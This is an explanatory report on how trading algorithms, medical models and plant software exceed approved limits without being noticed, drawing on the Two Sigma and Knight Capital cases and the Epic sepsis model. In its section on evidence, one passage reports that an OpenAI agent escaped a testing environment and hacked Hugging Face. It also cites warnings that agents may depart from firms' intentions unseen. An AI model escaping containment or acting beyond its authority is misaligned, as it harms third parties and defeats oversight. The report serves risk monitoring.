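# AI systems in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure that exceed their limits undetected

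## The limits these systems work under and what counts as an undetected breach

Banks, hospitals and the operators of power, water and transport systems use software to score loan applications, place orders on exchanges, warn nurses that a patient may be developing an infection, and adjust pumps and valves. The organisations that run these systems set limits in advance on what they may do. A limit can be a number, an approved use or a safe operating range. A breach is an action or state outside a limit, whether or not harm follows.

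Software can exceed a limit without anything looking wrong. A trading algorithm that holds more shares than it is allowed to keeps trading, and a diagnostic model used on patients it wasn't meant for still returns a score. Whether anyone notices depends on what people measure and how often they check.

### How each sector sets its limits

A trading firm usually puts several numerical limits on the same strategy because each catches a different problem. For example, a firm might limit an algorithm to holding 50,000 shares of any one company, ordering 5,000 shares at a time, and losing $2 million in a day. The order-size limit stops a single mistyped or miscalculated order, but it doesn't stop a program from sending the same 5,000-share order forty times, so the firm also limits the total position it holds after all its trades. The loss limit catches problems that get past both, but only after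 the firm has lost money. All these limits rely on the firm's count of its own trades. If completed orders fail to reach the program that adds them up, the algorithm can pass 50,000 shares while the risk manager's screen still shows 10,000.

Firms also limit risk before any loss occurs, commonly with value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. In one line:

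A 99% one-day value at risk of $10 million means there is a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in one day, so a larger loss should occur on about one trading day in a hundred.

A one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only two or three trading days a year. It doesn't measure how large the losses on those days will be. A portfolio breaches its limit when its value at risk exceeds that limit, whether it makes or loses money that day. Under a limit of $10 million, a portfolio with a value at risk of $8 million is within its limit even if it loses $12 million in a day, while one with a value at risk of $15 million is in breach even if it makes a profit. Because a model produces the value at risk figure, an error in the model can hide a breach from the people monitoring the estimate.

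Boards set broader limits above these figures. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, says that a firm's board decides how much risk to accept, and of what types, and may rule out some uses of AI, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. Limits on software that acts on its own often concern what it may do without permission more than amounts. Reuters (2026) reported in June that the draft proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above a certain size. The final version of October 2026 asks firms to set clear triggers for when such software must seek a person's consent, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

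In medicine, the main limit is a device's intended use, meaning the purpose, patients and setting for which a regulator authorised it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared most AI-enabled devices through a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, and the comparison includes intended use (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). For example, the TriVerity test, which the FDA authorised in 2025, analyses RNA in a blood sample to distinguish between bacterial infection, viral infection and non-infectious illness. Its intended use is to help staff triage emergency department patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (BioSpace, *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*).

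A hospital adds its own clinical protocol, which sets out who orders a test, who reads the result and what they do next. It might require a physician to examine the patient before anyone withholds antibiotics because of a "viral" result. Running TriVerity on an ordinary ward, on a patient a week after surgery, would fall outside the intended use even if the result were correct. American doctors are often allowed to use an authorised device outside its intended use on their own judgement, so this kind of breach is not necessarily an offence.

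Much hospital software has no official intended use. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed administrative tools, electronic patient records and some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Decision-support software is excluded only if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The working limits for such products are the vendor's instructions and the hospital's protocol. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative models, which produce text or images on request. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks that open-ended inputs and variable outputs can make a product's intended use harder to confine. A chatbot that a patient can ask anything has many more ways to stray from its approved purpose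 than software that reads one kind of scan.

Operational technology means the computers and equipment that monitor and run physical processes such as power, water and transport. Its most important limit is the operating envelope, the range of physical conditions and actions within which a machine or plant should stay. For example, a waterworks might require its controller to keep chlorine between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre and never to run a certain pump against a closed valve. The chlorine rule limits a single reading, but the pump rule limits a combination. It is safe to close the valve or to run the pump, but doing both at once can wreck the pump, and an alarm that checks each reading separately would miss the problem. A vehicle's envelope also includes road and weather conditions, so a driving system designed for dry motorways is outside its envelope on a flooded lane, even if it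 steers well.

### Errors, breaches and time to detection

A wrong prediction is not by itself a breach. If TriVerity reports a viral infection in an emergency patient who turns out to have a bacterial one, the test has made an error within its intended use, and regulators expect some errors when they authorise a diagnostic test. A trading algorithm that builds a position of 60,000 shares against a limit of 50,000 has breached its limit, even if it sells the shares at a profit ten minutes later.

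A breach that causes no harm still deserves attention because it shows that the limit did not hold. It is also the kind most likely to go undetected. Organisations often rely on losses, injuries and customer complaints to notice breaches, and without these signs a breach can continue until conditions change and it starts to cause harm.

Errors become a breach when their rate exceeds a limit the organisation has set. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, recommends that plant operators set performance and safety thresholds below which they go back to non-AI systems. Where a hospital or bank has never set such a threshold, a model can get steadily worse without exceeding any limit, and people may later disagree over whether a breach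 took place. The sepsis predictor that the records company Epic supplied to hospitals raises this difficulty.

Time to detection is the interval from when a system crosses its limit, possibly long before the first loss, to when a person with the authority and means to intervene knows of the breach. An unread alert does not count as detection, and neither does a suspicion that an analyst keeps to herself. A breach is undetected throughout this interval, so the term covers breaches that people found late as well as those that nobody has found.

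How quickly a breach must be detected depends on the process. A trading program can build a ruinous position in minutes, while a bad maintenance forecast may leave weeks to catch the error. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences the control of a plant, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The FSB similarly warns that software agents at banks may depart from the firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene in time.

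It helps to ask of every case how long the breach went undetected, who found it, and what it exposed in the meantime. The firm's own controls worked, perhaps slowly, if they raised the alarm, but failed if a customer, an outside researcher or a regulator found the breach first. Exposure is wider than harm. A hospital that ran 10,000 patients through a model outside its intended use put all of them at risk, even if it cannot show that any were injured. Injury is hard to show partly because nobody can observe what care the patients would otherwise have received.

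### Fixed-rule software, learned models and agents

Fixed-rule software follows rules that people wrote and learns nothing from data. CISA's industrial examples are ladder logic, a long-established way of programming plant controllers, and some plant safety systems. Developers fit a learned model to data from past cases and then apply it to new ones. Banks use learned models to score credit, and plants use them to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Large language models are also learned models, but engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps on someone's behalf, using tools, accounts or equipment.

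Fixed-rule software follows its instructions, so a breach comes from a wrong rule, a botched installation or a situation the programmers did not foresee. A learned model can go wrong without being altered if conditions change. For example, it may lose accuracy when a plant alters the production process it was trained on. People can also change a model after its approval, as happened at the hedge fund Two Sigma.

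An agent's range of possible actions is open-ended. The FSB points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The board's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An agent approved in March may therefore be able to do much more by June than the approval covers.

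Working systems often mix the types. One large bank in the FSB's case studies built an agent that looks for emerging fraud patterns and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. If one of those rules wrongly blocked thousands of payments, the immediate cause would be a fixed rule, but an agent would have drafted it and a person would have approved it.

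Some of the best-documented breaches involve fixed-rule software, but they are also relevant to learned models and agents. Detection depends heavily on whether anyone checks which version of a program is running, whether an alert reaches a person who can act on it, and whether a separate mechanism can stop the program. These safeguards can fail in the same way with any kind of system. Failures of fixed-rule software are also easier to reconstruct, since investigators can read the rule that misfired and usually reproduce the result. CISA notes that the difficulty of understanding an AI model's decisions makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit. An organisation that missed a breach by software it could read therefore has little reason to expect that it would catch one by an AI model.

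An old trading program is a limited comparison because it doesn't show how often changing data will undermine a learned model. The FSB's final guidance, as quoted by CNA, also raises the possibility that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways," and the old program is no guide to that either.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about breaches varies widely in strength. The strongest is an official finding, which is the conclusion of a regulator, court or accident investigator, usually one with the power to demand records. However, in many American enforcement cases the firm settles without admitting or denying the findings. An allegation is a claim that no such body has yet upheld, such as a lawsuit, a whistleblower's complaint or a press report from unnamed sources. A company's own account of an incident is closer to an allegation than to a finding because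 the company chooses what to disclose, but an admission that damages the company is easier to believe than an accusation against a rival.

An experiment can prove that a breach is possible and sometimes show how it happens, but researchers arrange the conditions, so the breach rate they measure does not carry over to a bank or a hospital ward. Checking a deployed model against a hospital's stored records is closer to practice because the data come from real patients, though such a study may still leave open what clinicians did with the model's scores.

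A plausible scenario is a reasoned account of something that could happen but has not been observed. Much of the official guidance on agents consists of such scenarios, and a warning from an authoritative body is still not a finding. Related incidents can make a scenario more credible. In June 2026 the FSB listed cyber-attacks by AI agents among the things that might go wrong. In July, according to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This incident makes the FSB's scenario more credible, but it happened outside finance and so is not an observed case at a bank.

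### How widely organisations use these systems

The most widely circulated figure for finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of 352 financial firms, 52% said they were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Fintechs (57%) were ahead of traditional institutions (45%). Reuters set the 52% beside the FSB's warnings in June, which could mislead readers. The firms, surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, volunteered and rated themselves, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions, so 52% is a poor estimate of the share of the world's banks that are adopting agents. A firm counted as adopting agents may also only be piloting one in customer service, with no authority to trade. The FSB found little evidence so far of generative AI in fully autonomous trading.

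Counts of AI-enabled medical devices differ somewhat. The Congressional Research Service, citing the FDA, gave about 1,450 authorised devices in June 2026 and noted that none appeared to use generative AI. BioSpace had reported more than 1,500 as of April, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gave about 1,600 in September. These counts of authorisations don't show how many hospitals use the devices or on how many patients, and they are a weak guide to benefit. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every device cleared by 5 December 2025. He linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

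CISA describes uses of AI in operational technology but does not count them. Engineers have applied machine learning and statistical models to infrastructure for many years. Predictive models typically run close to the machinery, where some modern controllers use small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically run in the business networks, potentially on data that the operator has exported from the plant. Because CISA's description includes both established and potential uses, it does not show how many plants let a machine-learning model control physical equipment, such as a valve.

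## When the running system is not the one that was approved

When a bank or hospital approves a system, the approval covers only the version its staff tested. Running a different version breaches that limit, even if the new version performs better, unless the organisation or its regulator agreed to the change in advance. These breaches are easy to miss because the altered system keeps the approved one's name.

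### From approval to live operation

When a bank introduces a learned model to score loan applications, for example, the code holds the instructions for reading an application and calculating a score. The parameters are the numbers the code uses, such as how many points to deduct for a missed payment. In a learned model, most of these numbers come from training on past loans. The configuration is the settings around the model, such as which agency supplies the credit histories and the minimum score for a loan. The release is when staff copy everything onto the computers that serve customers.

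Validators, who test the model independently of the people who built it, examine one combination of code, parameters and configuration. A later change to any of these can invalidate the test results. A programmer who speeds up a slow routine might accidentally make the model read a blank income field as zero. An analyst might cut the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 4, or an administrator might lower the cutoff for refusal from 600 to 500. The release can also go wrong even if nobody changes the approved version. If staff copy it to only nine of the ten computers, roughly one applicant in ten gets a score from last year's model.

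Firms often guard code more closely than parameters, which look like ordinary data and may be stored in an ordinary database. For a learned model, the parameters should be guarded more closely, because they largely determine how the model behaves. Someone who can edit them can turn an approved model into a different one without changing any code.

### Altered parameters at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades clients' money using machine-learning models that forecast the prices of shares and other securities. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, issued an order against the firm. According to the order, Two Sigma kept its models' code in a protected file but stored machine-learning parameters in a database open to many staff.

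The SEC (2025) found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in some models could hurt clients' returns, but that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. In 2022 the firm added a ticket procedure for parameter changes, but the tickets recorded the changes without anyone reviewing whether they were acceptable.

Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller at Two Sigma altered 14 models that were already in live use. The firm found the changes itself when it began to monitor the database, about 21 months after the earliest one. It had known of the weakness for more than two years before that change and could have introduced the monitoring in 2019.

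Some funds gained over $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered an unrelated violation: requiring departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. The funds that gained had also run on unapproved models, so looking only for losses would have missed those funds.

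The changes made some models copy others, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). Setting one number to zero can be enough to do this. Firms that combine many models want each new one to contribute something the others lack, so they may subtract the part of its forecast that existing models already supply. A "decorrelation" parameter controls how much they subtract. In a simplified form:

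Forecast the new model contributes = its own forecast − (decorrelation parameter × the existing model's forecast)

Suppose an existing model forecasts that a share will rise by 2%, a new model forecasts 2.1%, and the firm buys 10,000 shares for each percentage point of the combined forecast. With the parameter at 1, the new model adds only the extra 0.1%, so the combined forecast is 2.1% and the firm buys 21,000 shares. With the parameter at 0, the new model adds its full 2.1%. This counts the same prediction twice, so the combined forecast is 4.1% and the firm buys 41,000 shares, almost twice as many.

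If the share price then rises or falls by 2%, the firm makes or loses $41,000 instead of $21,000. A position limit of 50,000 shares would not stop the trade or raise an alarm. The new model would also look far more valuable than it is, because it gets credit for a forecast the firm already had.

The modeller's motive has been alleged but not proven. On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher, alleging that he had presented copied forecasts as unique ones to increase his pay. It is seeking repayment of his gains, a civil penalty and a bar on his working for an investment adviser. The same day, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that the scheme brought Wu about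 $23 million in inflated pay and that, after the firm caught him, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. As of that date he was a fugitive, and no court had ruled on the charges.

In a December 2023 court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses, blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*. If such changes were common, the firm's position would be worse, because an unknown number of other models might also have differed from their approved versions. The SEC found that numerous employees had unrestricted access to the database, which partly supports his claim, but its findings do not show how many used that access to change live models.

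### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of fixed-rule software on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. When Knight used it, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped the function once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function could now run without stopping.

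Seven years later, Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" would start the new function on an updated server, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

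On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. If a customer had asked for 1,000 shares, an updated server might have sent ten orders of 100 and stopped, while the eighth would have sent orders of 100 indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

From 212 customer orders, SMARS generated about 4 million trades in roughly 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Other investors were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

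Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The unexplained trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but this limit was not connected to SMARS, so orders kept going out after the account had passed it. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, so they had to know the figure to recognise a breach. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to work out where the new ones came from.

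SMARS stayed connected to the exchanges while technicians looked for the fault. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Reverting to the previous version is a common response when a fault follows an update, but the previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the reused flag. The seven servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

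The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the failure. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control could have detected the problem without any information about Power Peg, by flagging that the router had already ordered 50,000 shares for a customer who wanted 1,000.

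Knight had received a smaller warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and mistakenly left it in place on Monday morning, so the system used it to quote prices in the live market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted that system and added a test-data check to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also go live in the wrong state.

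Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market-access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Models that a supplier changes

Two Sigma and Knight owned the systems that went wrong and could have inspected them at any time. A hospital or bank that rents a model over the internet often can't inspect it, because the supplier keeps the only copy. The customer sends text or data to the supplier's computers and gets an answer back. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same name and connection, nothing changes in the code, settings and instructions that the customer's staff approved.

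Suppose a hospital tests a rented language model on 200 discharge notes in March and approves it for writing summaries. In June the supplier replaces it with a newer model that writes more fluently but more often leaves out a change of dose. Because the summaries look better, the first person to notice the omissions may be a pharmacist who happens to compare a summary with the full note. The supplier may have had good reason to consider the new model an improvement, since a model can do better overall on its customers' tasks but worse on the one that matters to this hospital.

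Even a more accurate model could cause a bank trouble. Suppose the bank blocks every payment that a rented fraud model scores above 0.80, and the old model scored 1% of payments that high. If the new model tends to give higher scores and puts 3% of payments above 0.80, the bank will block an extra 20,000 payments per million. The bank chose 0.80 to suit the old model, and that threshold may not suit the new one, much as Knight's flag was safe only on servers with the new code.

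*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists the "upstream provider silent update" as a kind of model drift in its classification of AI failures. It differs from data drift, where conditions change but the model stays the same. The category shows how an organisation can end up running an unapproved model without changing anything itself, but it isn't evidence that this has happened at a particular hospital or bank. For those sectors, the examples above are plausible scenarios.

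Bajaj also reports that 53% of 36 publicly verifiable incidents were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The incidents cover many kinds of failure, and Bajaj selected them rather than sampling from all deployed systems, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of supplier updates that go unnoticed. Bajaj counts the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software as an AI failure, a much broader use of the term than most readers would expect.

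### Comparing what runs with what was approved

All three routes require the same check, a comparison of the running system with a record of the approved one. This takes little effort for code and parameters. When validators approve a model, a program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from its files, and changing even one digit in a file changes the hash. The organisation stores this hash, recomputes it on every live computer at regular intervals, and investigates any mismatch.

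At Knight, this comparison would have shown seven servers that matched and one that did not, with up to five days left before the new orders arrived. At Two Sigma, it would have flagged the first altered parameter in November 2021, if the record covered the database as well as the code. It would also have worked without a ticket, because it does not rely on people to report their own changes. In both cases, the failure's invisibility was what Bajaj calls "incidental", meaning that a known check could have exposed the failure but nobody had put that check in place.

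The approved fingerprint should be stored where the people who build and run the model can't alter it. Otherwise, a modeller who changes the live parameters could edit the fingerprint to match. The record also has to cover how components are combined. Each version of Knight's code had been legitimate at some point, but the old code became dangerous when it ran on orders that used the flag's new meaning. A firm that goes back to an earlier version should therefore check it as carefully as a new release. For an agent, the record should also include its instructions, tools and access rights.

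A customer can't compute a fingerprint for a model it doesn't hold. It can ask the supplier to keep it on a fixed version and announce replacements, but it then has to trust the supplier to do so. It can also keep the test cases from the original approval and rerun them every night to compare behaviour. The hospital in the example would send the same 200 notes and count the summaries that omit a change of dose. Language models vary somewhat between runs, so a rise from four omissions to five could be chance, but a rise from four to nineteen would justify stopping the system until someone has spoken to the supplier. Rerunning test cases is weaker than checking a fingerprint because it detects only changes that affect the chosen cases.

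None of these comparisons can show that the approved version was sound. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested his models, before their release, on data that misrepresented how they would perform. A model approved on such tests would still match its fingerprint. Bajaj describes a similar problem in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, where a mistake in one line corrupted the calculations while the usual measures of progress looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with the published specification for the method. A matching fingerprint also cannot show whether an unaltered model still works when its patients, markets or machinery have changed since the tests.

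## When conditions move outside those the model was tested for

Conditions can change around an unaltered model. For example, patients may be older than those in the validation data, a laboratory may have changed its equipment, or borrowers may have started to default for new reasons. Drift is a change, after approval, in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* defines dataset shift as a mismatch between the people whose data were used to build a model and the people it is meant to serve. Such a mismatch can exist on the first day of use, before anything has changed.

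### Three kinds of drift

X is the data a model receives about a case, such as a patient's test results or an applicant's income, and Y is the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis or default. P(X) is how common each kind of case is, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X) is how likely the outcome is for a case with particular characteristics.

When P(X) changes, the model receives a different mix of cases. If a hospital takes over a cancer centre, its models will process data from many more patients with low white-cell counts. When a bank launches a phone app, its typical applicant may change from a 45-year-old with twenty years of credit history to a 27-year-old with two. The link between credit history and default may be the same as before, but the model learned it from few people like the new applicants, so its estimates for them are less reliable.

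A change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, changes how often a model's alerts are right. Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In winter, when 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 80 of them and 90 others, so 47% of its alerts are right. In summer, when 20 of every 1,000 have it, the model flags 16 of them and 98 others, so 14% of its alerts are right. In lending, a recession might double the share of borrowers who default from 3% to 6%. A model fitted in better years will then underestimate the risk of most applicants, even if the people who default are much like those who defaulted before.

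When P(Y|X) changes, the same facts about a case imply a different probability of the outcome. A new drug might halve the chance that a patient with certain kidney results ends up in intensive care, and a model fitted before the drug arrived would keep predicting the old risk. Borrowers with variable-rate loans and incomes of $60,000 might rarely default when interest rates are 3% but often when rates reach 7%. A model without interest rates as an input would give them the same score at both rates.

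The three quantities are connected:

P(Y) = the sum, over every kind of case X, of P(Y|X) × P(X)

A new mix of cases therefore usually also changes how common the outcome is. The kinds of change also overlap in the pneumonia example, where the chance that a flagged patient is ill fell only because the disease became rarer. They are still worth separating because they become visible at different times. A bank can see immediately that its applicants have become younger, but may wait years to learn how many of them default.

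Studies of medical models often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on data from outside the place where they were developed, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. These are differences between places, not changes over time, but they give some idea of how much a model can depend on the setting where it was developed.

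Good average performance can also hide a group of cases on which the model fails. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, examined 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates whether patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York will miss an appointment. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Women's health made up 42% of evening visits and only 6% of the rest, so the model was probably tuned to a different daytime population. Evening visits were 0.07% of all predictions, far too few to affect the overall figures. Drift can also be temporary. During heat waves, floods and storms, more patients missed appointments and the model's AUC, 0.646 on ordinary days, fell by up to 0.084.

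### Use creep

Staff can also take a model outside its tested conditions by gradually using it for patients or products it was not approved for, which is called use creep. A hospital might approve a fracture detector for adults' wrists, and a busy emergency department might then start using it on children's wrists, where growth plates can look like fractures. A bank might approve a credit model for car loans and later use it for small-business loans because the application forms have similar questions. In both cases the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but someone can identify the breach without statistics by comparing the case with the approved use.

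Software can make part of that comparison automatically. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a scan's type before passing it to a model. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the system rejected 92 of 607 jobs over about six weeks in 2026 because the study contained no images of the kind the model reads. The platform had collected these studies automatically, so the rejections are not evidence that staff misuse models, but they show that many unsuitable cases can arrive without anyone intending it.

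The check depends on the accuracy of the model's label, and an audit of the platform found one label that listed the wrong type of image. Image type is also easier to check than a patient's age or whether a loan is for a business or a car. Identifying a picture as a wrist X-ray doesn't establish that the patient is an adult.

Some models give confident answers to unfamiliar cases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm for classifying skin lesions scored 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety seen in real clinics. The algorithm performed especially poorly on diagnoses that were absent from its training data.

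### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

The medical records company Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

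In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis, using about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would need to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In 7% of sepsis cases, the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed.

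Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning the model requires before use, and that their threshold was low, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it was already missing. The AUC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

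Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated them from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

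The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals, in which the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the whole stay, 62% for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to use signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and treatments, which appear in the record too late for a warning to help.

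A model that predicts circulatory failure in the intensive care unit at Bern's university hospital has a similar weakness. Noori and colleagues found that its average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the latest laboratory result rose from under two hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could think a patient was improving when the score had fallen only because nobody had ordered a new test. The developers had anticipated this problem and checked for it, but their check excluded periods without recent results, which is when it occurs.

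### Alerts during the first COVID-19 wave

The Michigan hospitals had already switched off the Epic alerts once, in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts there and at three other health systems. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain some of this rise, because they left fewer and sicker patients in the wards, but they can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

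P(X) had clearly changed, since many of the records now came from people with a disease that did not exist when Epic built the model. The other two quantities may also have changed, because COVID-19 could have made sepsis more common or produced sepsis-like readings in patients who needed different care. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, because the nurses had complained.

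### Version 2 and the evidence to 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It also performed much better than the original when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

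The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed widely between sites. It was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At that catch rate, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The test also excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases at one health system because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage.

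The alerts were live during this study, which may have made the new version look more accurate than it was. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Their locally trained model still had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, and they found no drift over the study's five and a half months.

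The worst result comes from three other hospitals in the Boston area that had not retrained the model. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports its accuracy calculated in two ways. Taking each patient's highest relevant score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, as staff encounter them, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. In a simulation that muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later true one. The lack of local training may explain part of the poor result, since the Mass General Brigham model scored 0.84 on individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon.

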